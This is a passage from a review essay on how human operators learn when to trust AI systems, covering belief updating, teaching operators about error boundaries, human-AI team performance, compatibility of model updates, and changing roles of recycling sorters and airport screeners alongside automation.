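where p₀ is the starting belief, c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers since then, and S is how many past observations the starting belief is worth. Suppose someone starts at 90 per cent with S at 10, and the machine then gets six answers right and four wrong. The formula gives (9 + 6)/20, or 75 per cent.

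Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the benchmark, so in this example they would end at 82.5 per cent instead of 75. That difference would change the decision in Bansal's game, where accepting a label pays only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. A slow learner would keep accepting labels after the evidence no longer justified it. Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main predictor of whether people used its answer, so an outdated belief would affect what they did. The paper is inconsistent about the role of people's confidence in themselves. Its abstract reports that this confidence reduced reliance even when beliefs about the AI stayed constant, but its introduction reports no such effect once the analysis controlled for those beliefs.

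Most participants usually left their estimate alone after an answer and occasionally revised it by nearly as much as the benchmark, rather than moving it half as far each time. The same team reanalysed the data in Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, and found that 67.3 per cent of the trial-by-trial changes were exactly zero. The slope relating people's changes to the benchmark's was 0.494 overall, but 0.949 among the reports that changed. People were more likely to revise their estimate when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

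Some of the zeros may be sensible. Someone who is 90 per cent confident, with S at 10, should move to 90.9 after a right answer, and few people would bother to adjust a scale by one point. A wrong answer should move them down to about 82. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged report could mean real inertia, rounding, fatigue or a small change that the person didn't report. They also point out that 0.949 comes from only the reports that changed, so it does not prove that people are good Bayesians underneath.

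The benchmark is also uncertain because it depends on S. For 440 of the 720 blocks of ten trials, the researchers estimated S from what participants had said they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. For another 216, they used a fallback value of 10. After a single error, someone at 70 per cent should drop by 6.4 points if S is 10 but by only 3.3 if S is 20. A person who drops by 3.3 points therefore seems half as responsive as they should be if S is assumed to be 10, even though that drop is exactly right if S is 20. For this reason, the team repeated the analysis with fallback values of 5 and 20. People probably do learn too slowly in this setting, but the figure of one half is less certain than it looks.

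Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with a belief 10 points higher typically began the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict. A program that makes many grammatical mistakes might well be error-prone in general, and a user with no other information has some reason to expect that. Carrying a belief over is a mistake to the extent that the machine's abilities on the two tasks are unrelated, and the user often can't know whether they are related.

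A belief carried over from an earlier task can also last a while. Suppose two people's estimates of the machine's accuracy are 30 points apart after the grammar task, and so about 10 points apart when they start travel planning. If they see the same ten results and follow Bayes' rule with S at 10, they will still be 5 points apart at the end. If they update half as fast, they will be 7.5 points apart. An error boundary is harder to learn than overall accuracy because it requires a separate estimate for each kind of case, and a weakness that covers a fifth of cases would come up about twice in ten trials.

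Operators who choose which part of a task to do have another reason to understand the machine. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied such choices with hand-and-brain chess, a variant in which one partner names the type of piece to move and the other chooses the move. Twenty-one members of a chess club played with an AI partner and chose their role on every turn, which produced more than 1,100 choices. Before the main game, they played five turns from each of four practice positions, which gave them twenty turns to assess their partner.

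The AI played at a fixed rating of 1500, about the level of an intermediate club player, but the researchers did not tell the players its rating or which engine it was. The players' own ratings ran from 400 to 2200. The AI was far stronger than the weakest players but weak enough to be a liability to the strongest, so the sensible division of work must have differed a great deal between players. In interviews, players said their choices depended partly on how good they thought the AI was, which half of the turn was harder, and how much they wanted to direct the game. Many felt that naming the piece gave them more control.

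Players mostly kept the role they had. When they switched, their next moves tended to be worse, but this doesn't show that switching hurt them, because they may have switched when the position had become difficult, and difficult positions produce bad moves whoever is choosing. The experiment had no group who knew the AI's rating, which would have been a simple test of whether knowing your partner's strength leads to a better choice of role. It does show that people act on their estimate of a machine's ability when they can choose their role, and that other motives also affect the choice. A player who wants to run the attack may name the piece even while believing that the AI would name a better one.

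### Telling people in advance

If practice teaches slowly, people can instead be told where the machine fails before they start. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short statements of how an AI performed on particular kinds of case, with 225 participants who worked on fake reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy both by helping people spot the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was strong. A warning about a machine's limits also implies that it can be trusted elsewhere.

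A fuller course had mixed results. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) looked for groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, had a language model describe each group, and taught people with those descriptions and some examples. The course improved accuracy by about five percentage points when people had to decide whether a degraded road image contained a traffic light, but it made no clear difference when they answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help. The researchers suspected that the explanations accompanying the model's answers already gave people a way to judge them. People who received advice on when to rely on the AI without taking the course did worse and took longer.

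A lesson about the machine's limits may help only when people can't judge the answer from the output itself, which could explain the null result. A person shown a blurred photograph and a confident "no traffic light" has nothing in the output to inspect, so a rule about which kinds of image the machine gets wrong is new information. When the machine gives a weak argument for a wrong answer, people may notice the weakness without any rule. The nurses do not fit this explanation well, because their charts contained good evidence against the misleading predictions and they followed the predictions anyway.

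Another approach is to show people the situation before they see the machine's opinion. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested this with an imaginary Mars landing in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023). Participants recruited online decided whether to execute or abort a probe's descent, with advice from an "AI Mission Computer" whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Some participants first saw information about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, others also had to answer questions about it, and a control group went straight to the charts of the proposed trajectory. All participants recorded their own judgement of the trajectory before they saw the AI's.

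Srivastava and colleagues ran two phases with 90 people in each. In one, the AI judged every trajectory correctly. In the other, it was right in 60 per cent of the scenarios and failed under a condition that the researchers did not disclose to participants. They report that people who first received the background information made better judgements, trusted the AI more appropriately and were better at telling where it went wrong.

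The result is plausible, because someone who never looks at the weather can't notice that the machine fails in dust storms. But the background information also helps with the landing decision directly, so better decisions don't show that people had learned anything about the AI. The groups were also small, with ninety people divided among six versions of the display, or about fifteen for each. Each person did ten scenarios, and the fallible AI got only four of them wrong, which is not much to learn a pattern from. The reported improvement is interesting and worth repeating with more people and more trials.

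These studies mostly used volunteers and short tasks, and they measured performance soon after the lesson. A hospital would want to know whether nurses still remember the rule six months later, and whether they use it at the end of a shift when a red bar indicates that the patient is fine.

### When pairs beat their better member

A person and a machine working together usually don't do better than the better of the two alone, though they often should if operators generally knew when to trust their machines. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Pairs did better than people alone, so a hospital that compares its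 doctors with and without AI can see an improvement even when the AI alone would have done better still.

The average combines two different situations. When people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone on decision tasks. They did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

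If people settled disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair would do worse than its better member, whether that was the human or the AI. If people ignored the AI, pairs in which the human was better would only match the human. A gain of 0.46 therefore requires people to take the machine's advice selectively, and to be right more often than not when they take it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own answer.

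In one experiment they discuss, people classified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the pair 90 per cent. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the pair 69 per cent. Suppose that the person and the machine erred independently, and that the pair was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. Then the cases in which exactly one was right show how well people chose between the two answers.

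| | Birds | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 81% | 55% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Pair | 90% | 69% |
| Cases in which exactly one is right | 36% | 48% |
| Of those, share in which the pair chose the right answer | 86% | 60% |
| Share if the pair had always followed the better member | 61% | 69% |

The independence assumption is certainly wrong in detail, but the contrast between birds and reviews is too large to depend much on it. With birds, people chose far better than they would have by always using their own answers, while with reviews they would have done better to accept every answer from the AI.

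A person who can recognise a cardinal can reject the AI's answer of "sparrow" without knowing anything about the AI, so the bird-watchers may have chosen better than the review-readers without knowing more about the machine's limits. Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the machine both produce good choices, and the meta-analysis can't separate them because the experiments rarely measured what participants believed about where the AI failed. Vaccaro and colleagues could test whether explanations or displays of the AI's confidence made a difference, and found no significant effect of either. This is evidence against the idea that any extra information about the machine helps, though explaining one answer is different from describing the kinds of cases the machine handles badly.

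The teaching experiments come closer, but a gain over untaught users does not show that the pair outperforms its better member. An operator can learn a true rule about the machine, improve by five points, and still do worse with the machine than it would do alone. To show that knowledge of the machine's limits explains successful pairs, an experiment would have to assign that knowledge at random, measure the person and the machine separately, and find that the taught pairs beat both while the untaught pairs did not.

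There is also a simpler explanation for many of the losses. Bartlett and McCarley's calculations suggest that a person paired with a much better machine mainly needs to know that it is better. The people who read hotel reviews would have gained four percentage points just by knowing this. The nurses needed to know more, because neither they nor the algorithm was better on every case, and a wrong answer could mean a missed emergency.

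## Experiments in which the machine is retrained during use

The nurses, chess players and bird-watchers in these experiments were learning about a machine that never changed, an advantage many real operators lack. A few other experiments change the machine partway through, or tell participants that it has changed, to see how they respond.

### How a better machine can make a worse pair

In Bansal's labelling game, the operator earns 4 cents for accepting a right label and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one. An operator who knows exactly where an 80 per cent accurate machine errs averages 3.2 cents a case. The developer then installs a version that is 85 per cent accurate but makes all its errors on cases the old version got right. An operator with the old mental model still accepts the labels on the same 80 cases in every hundred, but now 65 are right and 15 are wrong. The operator earns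 260 cents and loses 240, an average gain of 0.2 cents a case.

The table compares this with a compatible update, whose 15 errors all occur in the 20 cases the old version got wrong. The figures are average cents per case.

| Operator | Old version, 80% accurate | New version, 85%, all errors new | New version, 85%, no new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old mental model | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
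| Accepts everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Knows the current error boundary | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

If all the errors are new, an operator who knows nothing about the machine and accepts every label does better than one who carefully learned the old version. If none are new, the old knowledge is only slightly out of date. In every hundred labels, the operator declines five that have become right, and so misses the extra 0.2 cents.

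After the incompatible update, each case earns 3 cents less than before until the operator learns the new boundary. Each case then earns 0.2 cents more than before the update, so it takes 15 of these cases to make up for each one handled with the old knowledge.

Whether an update is compatible can depend on who is using the machine. An update is locally compatible with an operator's mental model m if, for every x,

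[m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] implies A(x, h₂(x)).

An update is locally compatible if the new version is right wherever a given operator trusted the old version and it was right. Global compatibility drops the trust condition, m(x), so the new version must be right wherever the old one was, which makes the update safe for every operator. A doctor who never trusted a program with child patients loses nothing if the new version starts to make mistakes on them, but a colleague who did trust it with them may. Local compatibility is easier to achieve, but a developer with thousands of users can rarely find out when each one trusts the program or send each a different version.

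Developers can seldom avoid every new error, so Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 65/80, or 0.81. The formula gives 0 only when the new version fails on every case the old one got right, which a version with 85 per cent accuracy could not do here. The formula therefore contradicts their statement that the score is 0 when all the errors are new.

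An update with a score of 0.81 wipes out nearly all the operator's earnings. For an operator who trusted exactly the cases the old version got right, the score is the new version's accuracy on the labels the operator still accepts. Under the payoff rule, accepting is worthwhile only when that accuracy is above 80 per cent. If a wrong answer cost 4 cents instead of 16, the same operator would average 2 cents a case. The score therefore means little unless the reader also knows the penalty for a wrong answer.

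*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) counts the same events as a share of all cases, called the negative flip rate. A negative flip is a case that goes from right to wrong, and a positive flip is one that goes from wrong to right. The example has 15 negative flips and 20 positive flips per hundred cases, for a net gain in accuracy of five points, so a developer who reports only the gain omits the 15 cases that became wrong.

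### The 2019 experiment

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of compatibility in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, and their experiment on it is the founding result on updates. They hired online workers to play the labelling game for 150 rounds with a machine called Marvin, which labelled objects as defective or not. Because the true labels were random, the workers could learn when to believe Marvin but not how to label the objects without help.

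At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. For one group, the same description still fitted its errors. A second group got a compatible update. If Marvin had been wrong on blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only on small blue squares. A third group got an update that introduced new errors. The description of the errors grew from two features to three in both the second and third groups, so a more complicated rule alone can't explain why one did better than the other.

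Players who received the incompatible update did worse than they would have with no update, even though their machine had become more accurate. Compatible updates improved the pair's performance. Players' scores levelled off as they learned the first boundary, were disrupted at the update, and then levelled off again.

The size of the disruption is partly due to the experiment's design. If all the errors were new, as in the worked example, a player who had mastered the old boundary would have to master the new one in fewer than five rounds to benefit from the update over the remaining 75. Hardly anyone could learn that fast, because the player would meet less than one new error on average in five rounds. Over a longer period, the better machine could produce a net gain. An operator who took 30 cases to relearn the boundary would need another 450 to recover the loss, and would never recover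 it if another such update arrived first.

The experiment is good evidence that people build up knowledge of a particular version of the machine and suffer when that knowledge goes out of date. It tells us less about how long the harm would last at work, where feedback is usually slower than in the game.

### What ordinary retraining does to old successes

Bansal and colleagues tested whether incompatible updates are common, since rare ones would matter little. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, trained new ones on 5,000, and compared the two versions. They used two kinds of model and three datasets, which recorded whether convicts reoffended, borrowers repaid and hospital patients died, and they averaged each result over 500 runs.

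Every new version was better than the old one by the usual measure, the area under the ROC curve. For the hospital records, this is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A logistic regression that predicted hospital deaths had the lowest score. Its area under the curve rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but it got wrong 60 per cent of the cases that the old version had got right.

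The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients, whereas compatibility depends on its yes-or-no answers. A model can rank patients better but have a worse cutoff between yes and no. With a compatibility score of 0.40, the new version could match the old one's accuracy only if the old version had been right on no more than about 62 per cent of patients. The new version may therefore have been better at ranking patients by risk but given more wrong answers, which would make it a worse machine for an operator who sees only the answers.

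Going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is also a drastic update. A model trained on so few examples gets some cases right by luck, and a better-trained successor won't necessarily get the same ones right. Even so, the other five scores, from 0.53 to 0.76, show that a developer who trains only for accuracy should expect new errors.

### Training the machine not to make new errors

Ordinary training works by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the right answers. For a yes-or-no question, the usual choice is the log loss,

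L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and p is the probability the model gives to yes. Only one of the two terms counts for any given case. If a patient dies (y = 1) and the model gave that a probability of 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. If it gave 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. Cases the old version got right count no more than cases it got wrong.

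Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

D = 1(h₁(x) = y) × L.

The first factor is 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 if it got it wrong. Dissonance therefore repeats the log loss on old successes and disappears everywhere else. The full objective is

L + wD,

where w is a weight that the developer chooses. With w at 2, a confident mistake on a patient the old version got wrong still costs 1.6, but the same mistake on a patient it got right costs 4.8. The new version is free to correct old errors, and it pays three times over for making new ones.

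They also tried two objectives that rewarded the new model for copying the old model's probabilities, one everywhere and the other only where the old model had been right. Both did worse on all three sets of records. The first reproduces the old model's mistakes. The second still ties the new model to a weaker model's probabilities, which may be badly off even when the final answer is right.

As the developers raised w, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy, but later gains required larger losses. How far to raise w depends on how much harm a new error would do and how well operators could adapt. The objective also gives equal weight to every case the earlier version got right, including cases that every operator double-checks. A developer who knew which answers operators had stopped checking could put the extra weight on those, to aim for local rather than global compatibility.

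The obvious alternative is to retrain the people. Bansal and colleagues doubt this approach because updates may come too often for busy experts to keep retraining, a single update can shift the boundary in many places at once, and developers often can't summarise the shift in terms a person could use. They see retraining people and making updates more compatible as complementary, since a more compatible update leaves the operator less to relearn.

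### Whether people notice a new version

An operator might relearn faster if told that the machine had changed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested the effect of the announcement alone in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, by announcing updates that never took place. In their first experiment, 107 people checked three rounds of 30 images in which a supposed AI had marked human faces. The researchers told some of them that the system would update itself from their feedback between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable. The system's accuracy stayed at 80 per cent throughout.

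The announcement had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the system was or how much they trusted it. Those who heard it agreed only slightly that the system used their feedback correctly (4.7 on a seven-point scale), so some may not have believed the announcement. With about 50 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first round and the third, whatever the researchers had told them, although its accuracy hadn't changed. In two further experiments, a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Participants thought it was getting better, but its accuracy hadn't changed either. In an earlier version of the faces experiment, accuracy actually rose, fell or stayed level, and this made no significant difference. Honeycutt and colleagues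 suspect that trust falls as obvious mistakes about faces accumulate, whereas which words in a passage are most telling is more a matter of opinion.

People's sense that a machine is improving or declining can therefore come from the task instead of the machine, so it is an unreliable way to detect an unannounced update.

### Whether people assume that newer means better

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) told participants halfway through a 30-case task that the AI had been updated. They then gave different groups different explanations for the same predictions. Each explanation consisted of the two features that had contributed most to the prediction. For one group, these were the same features the old version would have used. For a second group, one of the two had usually changed, and for a third, both usually had.

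In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most knew little about. In two others, 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would default. In these two, the update made the explanations either more sensible (for example, citing the borrower's income instead of the month of the loan) or less sensible.

People could tell that the explanations had changed, especially if they had understood the old ones. The more change they perceived, the more accurate they thought the new version was. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to bring improvement and use the amount of visible change to judge how much. The AI's score did rise from 10 of 15 cases before the update to 12 of 15 after, but the rise was the same for every group, so a bigger change in the explanations did not indicate a bigger gain in accuracy.

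In the loan experiment, people said they trusted the AI more when its explanations became more sensible and less when they became less sensible, but how often their final answers agreed with the AI did not reliably change. This was harmless in the experiment because every group received the same predictions. It could be harmful at work, where an operator may feel uneasy about a new version and still accept its answers as often as before. Biswas and colleagues list a change in belief without a change in behaviour as one way calibration can fail, alongside slow updating of beliefs.

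Wang and Yin's participants also learned the old version poorly. The researchers chose the first 15 cases so that the same three patterns kept coming up, then asked one question about each pattern. Only 330 of the 1,167 people across the three experiments answered all three questions correctly. Most of the others had at best a partial mental model for the update to disrupt, so it makes sense that the effects on trust came mainly from those who had learned all three patterns.

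The announcement made no difference to people's estimates in Honeycutt's experiment, but people in Wang and Yin's took a visible change as a sign of improvement. This may be because people judging faces could see whether each answer was right, while those judging mushrooms and loans never found out. People may assume that newer means better when they have little evidence of their own. If so, the assumption will be strongest in jobs where people learn the outcomes late or never.

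### Showing what has changed

A demonstration can supply the missing evidence, but only if it shows the relevant behaviour. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a simple agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and trying to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent, corrected moves they disagreed with and received an updated agent. The researchers warned that an update could make the agent better or worse.

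One group received only a notice of the update, and the new agent took over automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups watched them on the board where each participant had just given corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the agents' scores differed most.

People judged which agent was better across all 18 test boards most accurately when they saw the board on which the agents differed most. The advantage was largest for harmful updates, which they judged correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the board they had been working on. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. The below-chance result fits a bias towards assuming that one's corrections have helped, though an agent chosen to follow those corrections may also have improved on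 that one board while getting worse elsewhere.

People found the familiar board more helpful for seeing how their corrections had changed the agent. A developer who asked users which demonstration they preferred could easily end up with the one that doesn't show the damage.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about the value of a plain notice. The group that received only a notice had the weakest agents, scoring 8.11 on average against 9.77 for the group that saw the biggest differences. But the notice-only group also couldn't refuse an update, so the effect of having no demonstration can't be separated from the effect of having no choice. A fair test would give people only the notice and let them accept or refuse each update.

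The winning method also needs more information than many developers have. To find the board where two agents differ most, someone must run both on many boards and score them by the user's priorities. A hospital could do something similar with past patients whose outcomes it knows. Even then, the case with the most striking difference can mislead, because a version that is better overall may look terrible on it. The participants also only had to decide which agent was better. That is easier than working alongside one, because an operator who filters answers also needs to know where the new version goes wrong.

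### New targets and general-purpose models

In almost all this work, the machine changes but the criteria for a right answer stay the same. The update doesn't change which of Marvin's objects are defective, and participants scored all the agents on the grid by the same rules, even though the agents had learned different preferences. Retraining a machine to find new targets changes those criteria, which the compatibility score doesn't account for.

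A hypothetical baggage scanner shows the difficulty. Of 1,000 bags, 50 contain a knife, 50 contain a lithium battery and 900 contain neither. The old scanner, designed to detect only knives, catches 45 of them and clears 880 of the 900 harmless bags. The retrained scanner catches the same 45 knives and 40 of the batteries, but clears only 860 harmless bags, all of which the old one also cleared. If batteries count as targets for both versions, the old scanner classified 925 bags correctly and the new one classifies 905 of those correctly, which gives a compatibility score of 0.98.

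The old scanner got none of the 50 bags with batteries right, so the compatibility score is the same whether the new scanner catches every battery or none. An operator could therefore receive a perfectly compatible update and still not know how well the scanner finds batteries or which kinds it misses. The operator also has no old habit to unlearn in this case. The experiments on compatible updates don't measure how people learn about a part of the job that the machine has only just taken on, so their results apply to new targets only where the update also changes how the machine performs on the old ones.

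Nobody can write down the error boundary of a general-purpose language model. An experimenter can describe all of Marvin's mistakes with two or three features, but the same language model may be used to summarise a report and to check a contract, and be unreliable in different ways at each. New versions also make new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in updates within several families of language model, with the highest rate above 60 per cent. Some of the flips in its summarising tests were only drops in a continuous score, which is milder than a right answer turning wrong.

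*MUSCLE* also found more negative flips when the new version was only slightly better than the old. A small net gain can result from many gains and losses that nearly cancel out, so an operator shouldn't assume that a slightly better version behaves much like the old one. The paper's own training method reduced the flips while mostly keeping the gains, and it worked best when the two versions performed similarly.

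Developers might be able to predict the new errors they can't prevent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in updates such as the one from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two generations of an open model. How hard the old version found a case, or how unsure it was, explained only part of where the new version failed, and a smaller part on harder tasks. Comparing the two versions' behaviour sometimes gave a better warning, but the best signal depended on the type of task, and combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. An operator therefore can't rely on a rule like "check the answers it used to be unsure about".

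Operators of these models may also not know that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in a provider's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends this concern from retraining to any change that affects the model's behaviour, including recalibration, revised inputs, a redesigned interface or altered oversight. It argues that providers should communicate important changes in a form that users are likely to understand and use, which takes much more than a version number or the notice the law requires.

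Ordinary users react to the updates they hear about. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of major releases of conversational AI and found that people saw them both as upgrades and as changes to a familiar system that affected its reliability and their trust in it. It recommends that providers keep established models available during a transition where they can. People who post on Reddit about a new model aren't typical operators, and their posts don't show whether they accept more wrong answers after an update. Keeping the older model available would still help, because operators could run the same case through both versions and compare the results.

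An organisation can do this more systematically by keeping past cases with known answers and rerunning them at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has announced an update. This can require many cases. If a new version fails on 5 per cent of a type of case that the old one always got right, 20 test cases of that type have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one failure, and about 60 are needed for a 95 per cent chance. A hospital with one program and a dozen types of patient could manage that, but a firm whose staff use a language model for hundreds of different tasks would have to choose which tasks to test.

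## Role shifts in systems at work when the targets change

The experiments on updates changed the machine but not the operator's job. In recycling plants and airports the job changes too, because the machines learn to find things that people used to look for. The evidence from both places is patchy, consisting mostly of engineers' accounts, company announcements and regulations, plus some good laboratory experiments with professional baggage screeners.

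### Retraining a sorting robot

In Robohub's *Deep Learning Meets Trash* (2023), Joe Castagneri, head of AI at AMP Robotics, explained how the company's robots pick recyclable objects off conveyor belts. A camera ahead of the robot photographs the belt, and software identifies each object and its position. The software ignores any object the plant has not set the robot to pick. There are often more target objects than the arm has time to pick, so the software plans a sequence that gets as many as possible before they move out of reach. The arm then picks up each object with a suction cup and drops it off the side of the belt.

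Castagneri said the company has to keep retraining the recognition model because packaging keeps changing. He agreed with the interviewer that the industry has a lot of "model drift", caused by continual distribution shift.

Plants can also change the targets without any retraining. According to Castagneri, staff can reset what a robot picks with a few clicks, including halfway through a day, or raise the priority of a valuable material. For a sorter further down the belt, a new setting can have the same effect as a new model, because the robot starts to remove things it used to leave. An object may get past the robot because the model didn't recognise it, because it wasn't on the pick list, or because the arm was busy. A sorter who knows only what the model can recognise therefore doesn't know what will come down the belt.

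People still do several jobs around these machines. Castagneri described hand sorters who pull bicycles, mattresses and bowling balls off the first belt because they are hard for a robot to grip and can break the equipment. *recAIcle* (2025), a paper from an Austrian research project on manual sorting, reports that people do the main sorting in plants with little automation. In highly automated plants, they mostly check quality and sort what the machines leave.

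The project also surveyed companies in and around Austria. Of the nine that sorted by hand, two had workers pick out the materials they wanted, three had workers remove impurities, and four did both. Nine companies are too few to show what is typical. A worker picking out cartons knows what to look for, while one removing impurities has to notice anything that doesn't belong.

### Bottles and cartons

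Retraining a robot can change the job of the person who sorts after it. Suppose a belt carries 300 bottles and 100 cartons past a robot and then past a person. At first the robot picks 90 per cent of the bottles and no cartons. Its makers then retrain it to pick 80 per cent of the cartons as well. If the update goes less well, its bottle picking also falls to 85 per cent.

| Robot | Objects it picks | Bottles left | Cartons left | Total left for the person |
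|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks 90% of bottles | 270 | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Also picks 80% of cartons | 350 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Same, but picks only 85% of bottles | 335 | 45 | 20 | 65 |

Before the update, the instruction "pick every carton" covers 100 of the 130 objects that remain, and the sorter can follow it without knowing anything about the robot. After the update, the sorter's job is to catch the robot's misses, most of which are bottles.

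Suppose nobody tells the sorter about the update, and the sorter continues to pick every carton and ignore every bottle. If the robot picks bottles as well as it did before, the plant still loses 30 bottles. If the robot's bottle picking has fallen to 85 per cent, the plant loses 45. In that second case the robot picks 65 more objects than before, or 24 per cent more, yet the plant recovers 15 fewer. A sorter who knew about both changes and caught four in five of the objects the robot missed would reduce the loss to 13 objects.

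To catch the bottles the robot misses, the sorter needs to know why it misses them. If the model fails on crushed bottles, the sorter can look for crushed bottles. If the arm runs out of time, the missed bottles look like any others, but they arrive in bunches when the belt is crowded. If the misses follow no pattern, the sorter has to look at everything. Even if the robot's success rate stays at 90 per cent after retraining, the 30 missed bottles may be of a different kind, because ordinary retraining doesn't ensure that the robot still catches the kinds it caught before.

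The new job involves much less picking but not much less looking. *recAIcle* reports that a sorter makes about 30 picks a minute on a slow belt and about 50 on one that moves twice as fast. At 40 a minute, 130 objects take more than three minutes to pick and 50 take just over one. The sorter still has to search the whole belt, now for scattered leftovers instead of a steady supply of cartons, even though the time saved on picking might give a manager good reason to assign a second belt.

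Many sorters leave before they can learn from experience what a robot misses. Castagneri cited data that put their average employment at three to six weeks. *Outlook on the future role of robots and AI* (Chertow, Reck and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry estimate that sorting jobs turn over about once a month, and reports that WM, the largest US waste company, fills about half of its sorting positions with temporary workers. A plant that wants its sorters to know the robot's weak points would have to post a list of them at the belt, along with the current pick list, and update it after every change.

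### A machine that learns from the sorter

The recAIcle system takes its training data from the sorters. One camera photographs the belt before it reaches the worker, and another photographs it after. Belt-tracking equipment aligns the two pictures so the system can identify which objects the worker removed. The developers use those removals to retrain the model, and a projector lights up objects that the model predicts a worker should remove.

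This arrangement gives experienced sorters some control over which objects count as targets. If they begin to remove a new kind of packaging, the model can learn to highlight it. But an object that a worker overlooks looks the same in the pictures as one the worker chose to leave, so a model trained on those pictures could learn to ignore the objects that people tend to miss. Human reviewers correct the model's low-confidence predictions, but this would not catch its confident mistakes. This danger is an inference from the design, and the paper doesn't report that it has happened.

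### What plants can and can't show

Castagneri said AMP's robots routinely exceed 80 picks a minute, compared with 30 to 50 for a person at their peak, and sort more accurately. These are a manufacturer's claims, and a pick rate doesn't measure what the plant recovers. In the invented example, the robot picked more objects while the plant lost more bottles.

Chertow and colleagues expect plants to employ far fewer sorters, and the remaining sorters to have more complex jobs that need extra training. Their scenarios, which they present as possible futures, draw on the research and trade literature, interviews and a workshop of 30 experts. They also cite company figures. One firm halved its labour needs at a new automated centre, and WM reported labour costs about 30 per cent lower, and key safety measures 40 per cent better, at fully automated facilities.

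A new centre also has a new layout and new belts, and the plants a company chooses to automate may differ from the rest. Without a comparable group of plants, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the robots. Judging whether sorters' knowledge made any difference is even harder. A plant with two similar lines could test this by retraining the robots on both, telling only the sorters on one randomly chosen line what had changed, and counting the recyclable objects that reach the end of each belt.

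### From explosives to other prohibited items

Airport screeners search X-ray images of cabin bags for a long list of prohibited items. Explosives were the first items they had much automatic help in finding. The software puts a frame around any part of an image that might contain explosive material, and the screener searches for everything else. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/187* (European Commission, 2015) set three standards for this equipment. Later amendments (European Commission, 2023) dealt with software that detects other prohibited items, such as guns and knives.

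The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) evaluates these newer systems and publishes a list of approved ones. The list had two entries at the end of July, one first notified in January and the other in April (ECAC, 2026). Each entry specifies the scanner, the version of the detection algorithm, the document describing how to operate the system, and the tray models. Approval therefore applies to a particular algorithm in particular conditions, and the list makes some of the design assumptions public. It also records a configuration change that ECAC's managers endorsed as not affecting detection. Such a change could still affect the screener's work, for example by altering how alarms appear on the screen.

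The new targets also change how well a person can check the machine. *Human-machine interaction in future AvSec screening*, by the consultancy Point FWD, reports that explosives systems rely mainly on an object's material, while the newer software relies mostly on shape. Many countries don't allow screeners to dismiss an explosives alarm based on the image, because the eye can't identify a material. Screeners can judge shapes, so when the software frames a pair of scissors, they can see whether it is right. They depend much more on the machine's known error rates when the alarm concerns a material.

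### From every image to alarms only

The other change is which images a person sees. Airport Improvement describes a two-week trial of a weapons-detection algorithm at Las Vegas's airport. Officers still reviewed every image, and the algorithm flagged possible weapons for them. The long-term aim was for officers to inspect a bag only when the system found an anomaly, and to spend most of their time on customer service. The article gives no figures for detection.

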